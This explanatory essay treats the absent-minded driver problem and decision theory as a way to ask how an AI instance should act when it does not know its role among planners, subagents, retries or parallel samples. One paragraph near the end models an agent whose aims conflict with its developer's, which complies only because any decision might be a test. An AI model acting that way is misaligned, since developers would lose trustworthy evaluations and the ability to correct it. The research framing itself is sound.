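# How an AI model instance should act when it does not know its role among other instances

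## What an instance may not know about its own role

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, which produces a long list of numbers called weights. An instance is one run of those weights on a particular text, and that text is the instance's context. The same weights can run as many instances at once, and a single job, such as repairing a fault in a large program, may use dozens of them. An instance's role is its place in the job. For example, one instance might plan the work while others carry out parts of the plan and another repeats a step that failed.

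People use a model's name loosely to refer to several different things. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on identity in AI systems, distinguishes the weights, the character that a model plays, a single conversation with its accumulated context, and the collective of all instances running at the same time. *The Pando Problem* also distinguishes the conversational instance from the model as a whole. The instance is the useful unit for the question of how to act, because the choice happens in an instance and depends on that instance's context.

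An instance has two sources of information about its job. One is the context. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the manual for the company's Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can reference when it generates a response, including the response itself. The standing instructions from whoever built the application count toward it, and so do the messages, the descriptions of available tools and the results those tools return. The other source is training, which can supply general facts. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct that the company tries to train into Claude, tells the model that it can lack persistent memory and can run as several instances simultaneously. But training cannot tell an instance which of those instances it is today. The developer fixed the weights before the job began, and every instance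 of the model shares them. Anything that distinguishes one role from another has to come through the context. (To say that an instance "knows" something means here only that its output can depend on it.)

An instance often knows little about its own role. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's document, observes that many instances exist very briefly and receive a subtask without learning how it fits into the broader setting. A human employee usually has far more context.

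### Four ways to be unsure of one's role

An instance may be the planner of a job or a subagent, which is an instance the planner has given one part of the job. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains how this works in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The planner writes a message summarizing the task, and the subagent starts from that message in a fresh context, without the planner's conversation or the files the planner has read. By default, the subagent runs on the same model. It also receives some general material, such as tool descriptions and usually the project's standing notes. But in its guide for developers who build their own agents, Anthropic warns that the prompt is the only channel from planner to subagent, so it must include any file paths, error messages and earlier decisions the subagent needs. A subagent in Claude Code can also start its own subagents,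 down to a depth of five, and an instance in the middle of such a chain is a subagent to the one above it and a planner to those below.

How much a subagent can tell about its role therefore depends on who wrote the brief and how well. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system whose planner can only delegate or finish, and whose subagents receive only an instruction and the context the planner selects. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a benchmark that tests how models write briefs for other agents, found that they left out background the receiving role needed, especially background that several roles share. Nothing in the resulting prompt shows the gap. Some models put the instruction to read a file inside the file itself. Omissions can also be deliberate. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users who want an unbiased check to ask for a subagent that does not see the earlier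 discussion. Under Anthropic's constitution, a planner counts as the user or operator of its subagents (an operator is a business or person that builds on the model), so its message can appear exactly where a person's request would. Anthropic acknowledges that roles will sometimes be ambiguous or clear only from context.

An instance may also not know whether it is a first attempt or a retry. Suppose a server error cuts a subagent off halfway and the user asks for the task again. Claude Code can resume the old subagent with its full history, which leaves no doubt. The planner may instead start a new one, which Anthropic notes begins with fresh context. The new subagent can't tell that it is a retry unless its brief mentions the earlier attempt. This matters whenever the work has effects outside the text. If the first attempt emailed a customer about a refund just before the connection failed,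 a retry that proceeds as a first attempt will send the email again. In chat, *The Artificial Self* points out, a user who meets a refusal can roll the conversation back and try another wording. The instance that answers next has no record of the refusal, though the user has learned something from it.

An instance also may not know how many others share its context. A developer can send one prompt to a model ten times and keep the best answer. Claude Code can similarly create forks, subagents that inherit the conversation so far and the same instructions, tools and model. Anthropic suggests using them to try several approaches in parallel from one starting point. Their contexts are identical up to that point, and the directive each then receives might not mention the others. An instance working alone should probably take the approach most likely to succeed, but one of ten whose results somebody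 will compare might add more by trying something less obvious. Unconnected people can also happen to give instances identical contexts. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to look for the best response to all of them, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices".

Finally, an instance may not know whether it is early or late in a long job. When a conversation outgrows the context window, some of it must be condensed or removed. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a method in which the model summarizes the conversation once it passes a set length, and the work continues from the summary. OpenAI offers a similar service, but its condensed record is not meant for humans to read. Chat applications may instead drop messages, starting with the oldest. An instance that starts from a summary can usually tell that something came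 before it, though it may not know how much, or whether the summary omits a step that an earlier instance took. If the oldest messages were dropped without notice, a late stage of the job can look like its beginning.

### Self-locating uncertainty

An instance has self-locating uncertainty when it does not know which of several instances it is, or where or when it is, even if it knows every other fact. Suppose the third and seventh calls in a job have identical contexts, and both can read a perfect log of the time, text and result of every call. Neither could tell from the log whether it was the third call or the seventh. Much of an instance's uncertainty is instead about what the world is like, such as whether the fault lies in the date parser or whether a server is running, and a complete description of the world would resolve it.

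The idea is older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares it to having a good map but not knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. The philosopher John Perry imagined an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building, yet still cannot say who or where he is. Another philosopher, David Lewis, imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, including that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. Perry's best-known case shows why this kind of knowledge matters for action. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He knew all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped and fixed the sack only when he realized that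 he was that shopper.

Some doubts about "where I am" are self-locating only on the surface. *Against Self-Location* (2024) gives the example of someone who wakes without an alarm and does not know the time. The sleeper wakes only once that morning, so each possible time belongs to a different way the world might be. In purely self-locating uncertainty, all the candidates exist in the same world, as when a man does not know whether he is Dr Evil or Dr Evil's duplicate. Ten parallel samples that know there are ten of them have this pure kind of uncertainty. An instance that might be a retry has a mixture of the two, because whether an earlier attempt failed is a fact about the world, and there are two instances it could be only if one did.

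*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies the distinction to an AI agent that may be running inside a simulation of itself. The agent knows how the simulating device works and is unsure only of its own position. By contrast, a person who discovered that our world was a simulation would have to rethink their whole picture of the world.

When an instance doesn't know which of two states the world is in, only one of them is real, and its choice takes effect only there. If it instead doesn't know which of two positions it holds in the same job, both may be real, with an instance in each. A rule for what to do on seeing this context will then operate in both positions.

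### The absent-minded driver

The standard problem of this type comes from game theory. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, and if he passes both he will have to spend the night at a motel. He knows he is absent-minded and that at an intersection he will not be able to tell whether it is the first or the second, or remember whether he has already passed one. He can only decide what to do at any intersection he reaches, so he cannot follow a plan to pass the first and turn at the second. In the bar he decides never to turn and settles for the motel, because a plan to turn would take him off at the first exit. When he later reaches an intersection, he considers that it may well be the second,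 and turning now looks better.

In the bar, which is the planning stage, the driver chooses a rule for the whole trip and judges it by how the trip will go. At the intersection, which is the action stage, he judges a single act using his beliefs about where he is. His preferences have not changed between the two stages, and he has learned nothing, because he knew in the bar that he would come to an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein call the case a paradox because two reasonable principles conflict in it. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it unless information or preferences change. The second is that a person should at every moment do whatever has the highest expected payoff given the relevant beliefs.

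In the planning stage, the people who train an AI model or write its prompt usually decide how its instances should act. A model can also do this planning by asking what every instance with a certain context should do. In the action stage, the instance that currently has that context decides what to do.

The driver's problem can arise even with a good memory. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that he might have a perfect picture of every intersection in his mind and still be unable to infer that this one is the seventeenth. They also recall Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision-maker is an organization whose many agents share the same interests and act on different occasions. The organization either has to keep their instructions simple or has trouble passing messages between them. This closely resembles a job that runs on many instances of one model. Kovarik and colleagues consider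 the driver's problem directly relevant to an AI agent whose memory someone erases, or which knows that it is one of several copies with the same knowledge.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

The driver's best choice at one intersection depends partly on how he should treat his own choice at the other, and decision theorists disagree about that. The same question arises for two instances of one model that have the same prompt and can each either do a piece of work or delegate it. Under causal decision theory, an instance considers what its own act will cause and holds the other instance's act fixed. Under evidential decision theory, it considers what its act indicates. Because the two instances have the same weights and prompt, one instance's decision to delegate is evidence that the other will delegate too, so it weighs the consequences of both acts.

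*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, describes a case that challenges the causal view. An algorithm that knows it is running on many machines might consider what happens if all its copies make the same decision, and the agenda treats it as a fallacy to assume that only one copy will. A defender of causal decision theory can reply that one copy's decision still does not cause the others. *The Pando Problem* extends the evidential reasoning and suggests that similar systems could coordinate this way without communicating. The strength of this reasoning depends on how closely the instances' choices match. Developers commonly add some randomness when a model produces text, so two instances with the same prompt can still choose differently.

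### The delegation example

The driver's problem can be restated as a job for a language model. A piece of software calls the same model up to twice in succession. Each call can do the work or delegate it, and if the first call delegates, the second receives the same brief. The software has truncated the brief, so both calls see only the same few lines, which tell them to repair the date parser and to either do the work or delegate it. They also have the same tools. The designer intended the first call to plan. It doesn't have room for the long test output, so the job fails if it tries to do the repair itself. The second call has enough room, but if it also delegates, a simple script takes over and produces a poor but usable repair.

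| First call | Second call | Payoff | In the driver's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work | Never runs | 0 | Turns at the first exit, into the disastrous area |
| Delegates | Does the work | 4 | Turns at the second exit and gets home |
| Delegates | Delegates | 1 | Passes both exits and stays at the motel |

Each call may know everything in this table, from training or from the brief, and still be unable to tell whether it is the first or the second. The second call exists only if the first one delegates.

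The example is an illustration that uses the payoffs Piccione and Rubinstein gave the driver, rather than payoffs measured on a working system. Its truncation is also harsher than usual, since a planner normally writes a new brief for each subagent, and the wording gives the subagent some clue to its role. Piccione and Rubinstein do not let the driver use any external device to keep track of where he has been, so the first call likewise may not add a line to the brief saying that one call has already passed it on.

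## Describing the situation and finding the best plan

The delegation example is small enough to solve exactly, and the same method works for larger jobs. Game theorists draw such a problem as a decision tree, a diagram that starts at a single point, the root, and branches wherever events could go more than one way. Each path from the root to an end is one possible run of the job. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard definition, in which the decision-maker chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others.

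### Drawing the tree

For a job that runs on instances of a model, a designer can build the tree in five steps.

1. List every decision point, meaning every moment in some possible run at which an instance has to choose. The delegation example has two, the first call and the second.
2. Mark the chance moves, which are events that no instance controls, such as a dropped connection, and give each outcome a probability. The delegation example has none.
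3. Group the decision points at which an instance would have the same context. These groups are the information sets. Both calls see the same few lines, so they form a single information set.
4. Give each ending a payoff. In the example these are 0 for a failed job, 4 for a good repair and 1 for a poor one.
5. Write the expected payoff as a function of the policy, and find the policy that makes it largest.

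Grouping decision points into information sets needs the most care. All the points in a set must offer the same actions. Two calls with different tools belong to separate sets, because the tool descriptions in their contexts differ. Strictly, even one different character separates two contexts, because a policy could respond to it, but a model might not be able to use that difference. Piccione and Rubinstein also count a failure to draw the necessary inference as imperfect recall, so a designer can reasonably merge contexts that the model cannot tell apart in practice. An instance may know the whole tree and can form beliefs about where it is in the information set, but its policy has to be the same at every point in the set.

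A decision-maker has perfect recall if every path into an information set contains the same sequence of its own earlier information sets and actions. It could then reconstruct its past from its present context. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of imperfect recall. A forgetful agent has forgotten an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision. An absent-minded agent cannot remember whether it has already made the decision. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a soccer player who picks a side for a penalty kick before the whistle, forgets his choice, and picks again just before kicking. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match. The player is forgetful but not absent-minded, because he knows he is making the second choice.

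A tree has absentmindedness if any path from the root to its end enters the same information set more than once. In the delegation example, the path on which the first call delegates enters the same set twice.

### The best policy for the delegation example

With one information set and two actions, a policy is a single number p, the probability that a call delegates. Each call makes its own random draw. The first call does the work with probability 1 − p, and the job fails. With probability p(1 − p) the first call delegates and the second does the work, which pays 4. With probability p² both delegate, which pays 1. The expected payoff is each ending's payoff times its probability, added up:

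0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The curve has slope 4 − 6p, so it rises until p = 2/3 and then falls. The expected payoff at the peak is 4/3.

| Probability of delegating | Job fails (pays 0) | Good repair (pays 4) | Poor repair (pays 1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

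Piccione and Rubinstein got the same result for the driver, who does best to leave the highway with probability 1/3 at each intersection. This policy is planning-optimal, meaning it has the highest expected payoff when judged before the run begins. The driver's best fixed action is never to turn, which gives a payoff of 1.

Under these payoffs, the best policy fails outright a third of the time, while always delegating never fails. Always delegating would be best if a failed job lost the designer 2 points or more instead of scoring 0, or if a poor repair were worth at least half as much as a good one.

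If each call knew its role, the first would delegate, the second would do the work, and the payoff would be 4. Without that knowledge, the best policy yields only 4/3, so the truncated brief lowers the payoff by 8/3. A designer who can add a line about roles to the brief should usually do that before worrying about probabilities.

### When randomizing can help

If a decision tree has no absentmindedness, then for every policy that randomizes, some policy of fixed actions does at least as well. For any tree with absentmindedness, one can choose payoffs for its endings so that some randomizing policy beats every fixed one. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this and credit the result to Isbell's 1957 paper.

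The proof of the first half takes one information set at a time and holds the policy constant everywhere else. Without absentmindedness, a run enters the set at most once. The expected payoff is therefore an average of what each available action would bring, weighted by the actions' probabilities, plus a constant for the runs that never reach the set. An average can't be larger than its largest term, so taking the best action with certainty never lowers the payoff. Repeating this for every information set removes all randomness from the policy.

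For the second half, suppose some path enters the same information set twice. Every decision point has at least two actions, so there is an ending that a run can reach only by acting differently on the two visits. Let that ending have a payoff of 1 and all others 0. A policy with a fixed action acts the same way on both visits and never reaches that ending, but a policy that gives every action some probability sometimes does. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, give the smallest case. Its payoff is x(1 − x), where x is the probability of one of two actions. Either fixed action yields 0, and choosing by a fair coin yields 1/4. The good repair in the delegation example is an ending of this kind, because it needs one call to delegate and the other to work.

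This works only if each call has a separate draw. If a single toss before the run decided both calls, the expected payoff would be an average of the payoffs of two fixed policies, so it could not exceed the better one.

Absentmindedness makes a random policy worth considering, but the best policy may still be fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein give a decision tree with two information sets, and a run can enter one of them twice. If a and b are the probabilities of taking a particular action at each set, the expected payoff is a²b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − b). This is below 1 unless a and b both equal 1, so the best policy contains no randomness.

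The squared terms appear because each repeated visit multiplies by the same probability again. Every tree's expected payoff is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues show in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) that finding the polynomial's maximum can be computationally hard when the tree is large.

### A team with one set of instructions

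If the decision-maker in the tree is an organization, as in Isbell's reading, its policy is all the instructions it gives its agents in advance, and the arithmetic stays the same. Gimbert and colleagues treat the card game bridge this way. Two partners want the same result but may not tell each other their cards, so one can model the partnership as a single player who forgets one hand when playing the other.

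This reading suits instances of one model because their shared weights act as a single set of instructions. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) consider agents that run on the same source code, which different users may deploy in different settings, and argue that it can be useful to treat all of them as one agent. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) describe planning for such a team as a choice behind a "veil of ignorance", a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls. The planner must write instructions for every situation before anyone knows which agent will face which situation. They expect this kind of planning problem to be common where AI systems share code or learned parameters.

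An ordinary organization can assign different tasks to different employees, an advantage that identical instances lack. Sudhakara and Nayyar (2023), in *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information*, note that a team whose members can have individual instructions never needs to randomize. They also consider agents that do not know whether they are agent 1 or agent 2, and so must follow the same strategy. In their example, two agents incur a penalty of 1 if they take the same action and no penalty if they take different ones. Under any fixed strategy, both agents take the same action and the penalty is 1. If each agent instead flips its own fair coin, the expected penalty falls to 0.5. With individual instructions, it would be zero.

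A team may also be able to pass on an order when it can't pass on the reasons for it. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine an officer in the field who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can signal whether to fire. Similarly, a planner may have too much context to hand over but still be able to tell a subagent what to do in one line. If so, the tree should include the order as one of the planner's actions. The subagent's context then depends on the order, and decision points that would otherwise look alike fall into different information sets.

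### Trees for the four kinds of uncertainty

An instance that does not know whether it is a planner or a subagent may be in the driver's position, where one run contains both roles. But the software might instead use the ambiguous brief for only one role per run, so that chance picks the role at the start and no run contains both decision points. Then there is no absentmindedness, and a fixed action is best. Suppose a planner earns 4 by delegating to a capable specialist and 0 by doing the work, while a subagent earns 1 by delegating and 4 by doing the work. If the instance is a planner with probability q, always delegating yields 1 + 3q on average and always working yields 4 − 4q. Delegating is better when q is above 3/7, and working is better when q is below it. Choosing randomly between the two actions yields an average between these two values.

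When a retry is possible, the tree has a chance move in the middle of the run. An instance that has to email a customer about a refund can send the email at once or first check the outbox, which takes a little time. In 5 percent of runs, the connection drops after the email has gone out, and a new instance starts with the same brief. Those runs enter the information set twice, so the tree has absentmindedness. A fixed action is still best, because the first attempt sends the email whether or not it checks, so the time lost or harm done by each attempt depends only on what that attempt does. With at most one retry, always checking means an average of 1.05 checks per run, and never checking means an average of 0.05 duplicate emails. The instance should always check if a duplicate is more than 21 times as bad as the delay from a check.

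Parallel samples run at the same time, but a decision tree puts moves in sequence. The designer can place the samples in the tree in any order, as long as no sample observes the others' moves. With two samples and two actions, the first sample has one decision point and the second has two, one for each action the first might have taken. All three points look the same to the instance, so they form one information set. Every path through the tree enters that set twice, so the tree formally has absentmindedness, even though no instance has forgotten anything.

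Whether the samples should randomize depends on how their results combine. Emmons and colleagues give an example with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if both go to the same place. The best shared policy is to flip a fair coin, which has an expected payoff of 1.5. In another version, each group is so large that it needs both taxis, and flipping a fair coin is then the worst shared policy. They also describe ten robots that get a reward of 1 if all choose action a, and slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. If the robots randomized between b and c, they would get that combination at most about 39 percent of the time, so they should all choose a.

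Suppose ten samples from a language model are looking for a fault that lies in the date parser with probability 0.6 and in the time-zone table with probability 0.4. Each sample can investigate only one of them, and the job succeeds if any sample picks the right one. If all ten investigate the date parser, the job succeeds 60 percent of the time. If each tosses a fair coin to choose, it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. An instance working alone should always investigate the date parser. If an instance does not know whether it is alone or one of ten, the tree begins with a chance move that sets the number of samples. If the two cases are equally likely, the best policy is for each instance to investigate the date parser with probability of about 0.72.

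These gains arise because the value of one sample depends on what the others do. When a thousand people send the same message and each person's outcome depends only on the reply that person receives, the total payoff is the sum of the individual payoffs, and no random policy beats the best fixed reply. Randomizing can help when the replies also serve a common purpose. Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper gives the example of a system that recommends content on many phones, which have no contact with each other during the day. Its developers want to find out what people like and would learn very little by showing everyone the same thing, so the phones should randomize.

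Uncertainty about how far along a job is can take two forms. Suppose a summary leaves out which of two file-naming schemes an earlier instance chose, and a later instance has to use the same one. The later instance knows that it is late, so this is only forgetfulness. A fixed plan solves the problem, because if every instance picks the first scheme, the later one can work out what the earlier one did. Randomizing would make the schemes clash. But if dropped messages make a late stage look exactly like an early one, the instance faces a longer version of the driver's problem. The 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues includes a tree with three stages that look alike. Stopping at the third scores 10, continuing past it scores 1, and stopping earlier scores 0. Always continuing therefore scores 1. The best policy is to continue at each stage with probability 20/27, about 0.74, which scores about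 1.83 on average.

The same paper includes trees for an agent that cannot tell a test from real use. Chance determines how many times a developer simulates the agent before deploying it, and the simulated and real decisions share one information set. In one example, the agent's aims conflict with the developer's. Once deployed, the agent gets a payoff of 10 for the action it prefers and 1 for the action the developer wants. If it takes its preferred action in a simulation, the run ends and it gets 0. This gives the agent a reason to usually do what the developer wants, since any decision might be a test it must pass to be deployed.

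### What the tree leaves open

Two people can agree on every detail of a tree and still disagree about how to act in it. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein list details that the tree does not specify, including whether there is a planning stage before the run and whether the decision-maker can use random devices. These details can change what is rational when the decision-maker has imperfect recall, but not when recall is perfect.

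The driver can keep or abandon the plan made at the bar. An instance has no earlier plan if neither its training nor its prompt covers its situation, so it has to work out the policy itself. It may also be unable to randomize. If a developer sets a model to always produce its most likely continuation, both calls in the delegation example act alike, and the best they can get is 1.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, objects to the tree itself, arguing that one can and should describe decision problems so that no information set contains more than one decision point on a path. As Piccione and Rubinstein explain, he replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may act first. Each has his own information set and takes the other's behavior as given. Piccione and Rubinstein are not convinced, and point out that the new problem has a solution that the old one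 lacks, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an expected payoff of 2. Two instances with the same weights and identical contexts have no way to decide which of them should exit, so the tree with a single shared information set describes their situation more accurately.

The tree also has one payoff at each ending, which assumes that all the instances want the same thing. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) points out that identical agents can have different preferences if they state them with words like "my". Two nationalists may both believe in "my country right or wrong" and be on opposite sides. Two instances that each want "my subtask" to succeed could compete for the same resources. Armstrong distinguishes agents that serve a single cause, agents that care about everyone's total or average welfare, and selfish agents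 that don't care about their copies. The payoffs in the delegation example are for the job as a whole, so they suit instances that serve it as a common cause.

The best policy can depend on whether the aim is to maximize the total payoff across calls or the average. Suppose 1 is added to every payoff in the delegation example, making them 1, 5 and 2. The best policy for the job is still to delegate with probability 2/3, because the job gets the extra point whatever the calls do. Now suppose that each call that runs receives the job's payoff, and the aim is to maximize the total across calls. If the first call delegates, two calls run, so the payoff counts twice. With delegation probability p, the expected total is (1 − p) + 10p(1 − p) + 4p², which is greatest at p = 3/4. If the aim is instead to maximize the average per call within each run, the best probability is 2/3 again.

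## Which clues reveal an instance's role, and how well models read them

Two decision points belong to the same information set only if nothing in the instance's context distinguishes them. In working systems, there is usually a clue that does, such as a label in the instructions, a missing tool or a record of earlier steps. Each kind of clue resolves only some of the instance's uncertainty about its role.

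| Clue | Planner or subagent? | First attempt or retry? | Alone or one of several? | Early or late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, if it includes a role label | Rarely, since attempts usually share it | Possibly the number of samples, but not which one this is | Rarely |
| Tool list | Suggestive | No | No | No |
| Form of the brief | Often | Only if it mentions an earlier attempt | Only if it mentions the others | Sometimes |
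| Run or attempt number | No | Yes | Yes, if each sample has its own number | Yes, if it counts steps |
| Timestamp | No | Only next to a record of the first attempt | No, if the samples start together | Only next to the job's start time |
| Earlier outputs | Misleading in a fork | Yes, if the first attempt's record survives | No | Usually, unless the software has dropped them |

The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions. A fork, as before, is a subagent that starts with a copy of its parent's conversation.

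### What developers tell their instances

The clearest clue is a plain statement of the role. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Multi-Agent Orchestration v2*, reproduces the message that a new subagent receives in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to the message, the instance is newly spawned, belongs to a team, and may start subagents of its own, and its answer will go straight to its parent agent. The message also identifies the earlier conversation as a copy of the parent's, included only as background, and the next message as the assigned task. An instance that reads this knows it is a subagent, but it can't tell whether an earlier subagent tried the same task and failed.

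Tool lists are weaker evidence. According to Anthropic, most of Claude Code's built-in subagents have a restricted set of tools, so an instance that can read files but not edit them may well be a subagent. But the instance has to know which tools a planner normally has, because no error or permission request shows that a developer left one out. A full set of tools proves little, because a subagent gets every tool open to subagents unless the developer lists particular ones. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, exempts subagents from its usual tool limits if they are in sessions that a user can open and type into.

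A brief's style can also suggest who wrote it. *You are the Root Agent*, an instruction file in a copy of Codex's source code, advises planners to give subagents tight scopes, with file paths, commands and expected outputs. A planner probably wrote a brief in that form, although a careful programmer might write the same thing. A brief may not mention the other subagents. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, the planner gives each software release to a separate subagent and asks it to use only that release's notes. In Claude Code, however, a subagent that can message other agents automatically starts with a list of their names, unless it is a fork.

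Retries get much less attention. When a Claude Code subagent reaches its turn limit, the software marks its output as partial, which shows the planner that the work is unfinished. But Anthropic's guide doesn't describe any automatic notice to a replacement subagent. Messages from inside a subagent do include the identifier of the call that started it, and in one version of Anthropic's developer kit they also include an agent identifier that stays the same when the subagent resumes. A developer's application can read these fields and could copy this information into the brief.

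Parallel instances often have nearly identical contexts because this saves money. In Qwen Code, another programming tool, all forks share the parent's system prompt, tools and history, and differ only in the final message. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* explains that requests with the same beginning can share stored computation. An instance's only clue to which fork it is comes from a last line such as "Research A". When a developer samples one prompt ten times, the instances don't have even this clue, because their contexts are identical.

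A timestamp helps an instance work out its role only if the instance can compare it with another time. If the brief gives 9:00 as the start of the job and the clock reads 11:00, the instance is probably not at the beginning. A timestamp can't distinguish ten samples that start in the same second, because they all see the same time.

### Why reasoning cannot separate identical contexts

A language model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then samples one. Two instances with the same weights and context therefore begin with the same probabilities for everything they might write, including their reasoning and conclusions.

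Suppose both calls in the delegation example think at length about whether they are first or second. If the first call concludes "I am the first" with probability 0.8, so does the second. The first call is right 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, so they average one correct answer per pair. Tossing a coin would do equally well. More careful reasoning might change the 0.8 to 0.6 or 0.99, but it would change it for both calls, so the average would still be one.

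Random sampling can make the two calls reason differently, and their contexts then differ. This difference is not evidence about role, because each call was equally likely to produce either line of reasoning. Similarly, if two people in identical sealed rooms each toss a coin, neither can learn from the result which room they are in.

To tell which role it has, an instance needs new input that depends on that role, and it can often get some by using a tool. For example, an instance that might be retrying a refund email can check the outbox, where the first attempt may have left a message. The result enters its context and separates roles it couldn't tell apart before. This works less well for ten samples that start at the same moment, because they all see the same unchanged files.

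### Conflicting labels in copied contexts

A fork can have the opposite problem of too many clues. It inherits a conversation in which the parent received the planner's instructions, made the plan and spoke in the first person, so nearly everything in its context suggests that the fork is the planner.

In *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints*, Codex developer jif-oai (April 2026) explained that a forked subagent could see "stale or conflicting" guidance from its parent before its own instructions arrived. The fix removes the parent's role message from the copied history and adds one for the subagent. It removes only messages that exactly match the configured text, so if the parent had said while working that it would coordinate the other agents, that remark would remain.

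*You are the Root Agent* instead keeps both the root and the subagent instructions. Under these instructions, an instance is the root agent, Codex's name for the top-level planner, until it sees the heading of the subagent instructions. A fork that sees both sets should treat the subagent instructions as guidance on its local role, while the root instructions still govern at the system level. The fork must work out which root instructions count as system-level, including whether the instruction to delegate aggressively does.

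Claude Code apparently overrides part of the system prompt for forked instances. According to *Fork Mechanism*, an unofficial reading of the program's source code, each fork receives a message in capital letters telling it to stop and read. The message says that the instance is a forked worker, not the main agent, and should ignore its system prompt's advice to fork by default, because that advice is for the parent. Without the override, a fork that followed its system prompt could start more forks instead of doing the work.

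These measures show that developers took the risk seriously, but they don't show how often an agent mistakes its role. jif-oai doesn't report how many subagents acted on the wrong guidance. *You are the Root Agent* also warns that subagents can become confused if the world changes while they are idle, because their contexts then describe an earlier stage of the job. It doesn't report how often this happens either, but it recommends that the planner send updates.

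*The Artificial Self* also notes that later models have wrongly claimed to be ChatGPT, and that models readily claim to have made hidden choices when they made none. It attributes much of this malleability to models inferring their identity from cues in the conversation. A model that works this way will probably accept a false role label as readily as a true one.

### What experiments have measured

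Several experiments give indirect evidence of how well an instance might recognize its role, but none tests whether a model in a real job can tell if it is the planner, a retry or one of several samples.

The closest work is *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models*, presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. A model has to reach a goal in a grid world, a simple map of squares, without knowing which figure on the map it controls. People first find out which figure is theirs, then navigate to the goal. The task comes from cognitive science, where *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) treats self-orientation as part of having a self. An agent represents a body at a particular place and time and recognizes that body as its own.

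OpenAI's GPT-4o oriented itself efficiently, with near-optimal performance. o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, lacked this ability, but o3, another reasoning model, had it. The study attributes o3's success to more advanced training methods, such as backtracking. But o4-mini and o3 differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. It does show that more reasoning doesn't automatically make a model better at orienting itself. All three models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

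In the grid world, an agent can find out which figure it controls by pressing a key and seeing which one moves. Many jobs make this kind of test harder. A subagent can run a similar test if its role affects what its tools return. The absent-minded driver can't test which intersection he is at, because the two look and behave the same until he has turned or driven on.

An instance must also turn the evidence into sound probabilities and act on them. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested both steps in small two-player games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker. Three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five games against four kinds of opponent. At each decision, the model chose an action and then, in a separate call that did not include that action, gave its probabilities for the opponent's hidden state, such as the card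 in the opponent's hand. The researchers compared these with computed probabilities that are correct if the opponent plays a near-optimal strategy.

The error was the amount of probability that the model would have to move to match the computed answer. For instance, if the correct probabilities were 50 and 50 percent and the model stated 75 and 25, the error would be 0.25. The three models' average errors ranged from 0.250 to 0.288. Giving every possibility the same probability would have produced an error of about 0.34 or 0.35. A player that kept its starting probabilities whatever happened in the game would have done better than the models, with an error between 0.17 and 0.23.

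The models' actions also fitted their stated beliefs poorly. Their actions were best responses to those beliefs 39 to 53 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for random actions. In cases where a model's actions mostly responded to the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, but OLMo fell 4 points below it. The two calls described the opponent differently, which might explain part of the mismatch.

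Kingston and colleagues' results are a reason not to predict what a model will do from its answer to "how likely are you to be a retry?" They don't show how accurate that answer would be. The games hid a fact about the opponent, while the model's own place in the game was clear. The models were small and did not include reasoning models, and the computed answer was exactly right only for the opponent that played the near-optimal strategy.

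When the researchers gave the models more history, by adding a running summary and a transcript of recent hands, the models' actions became more varied in most of the games where the researchers could test this. The models' stated beliefs also moved further from the computed answer. Some of that movement could be sensible learning about a weak opponent, which this measure would count as an error.

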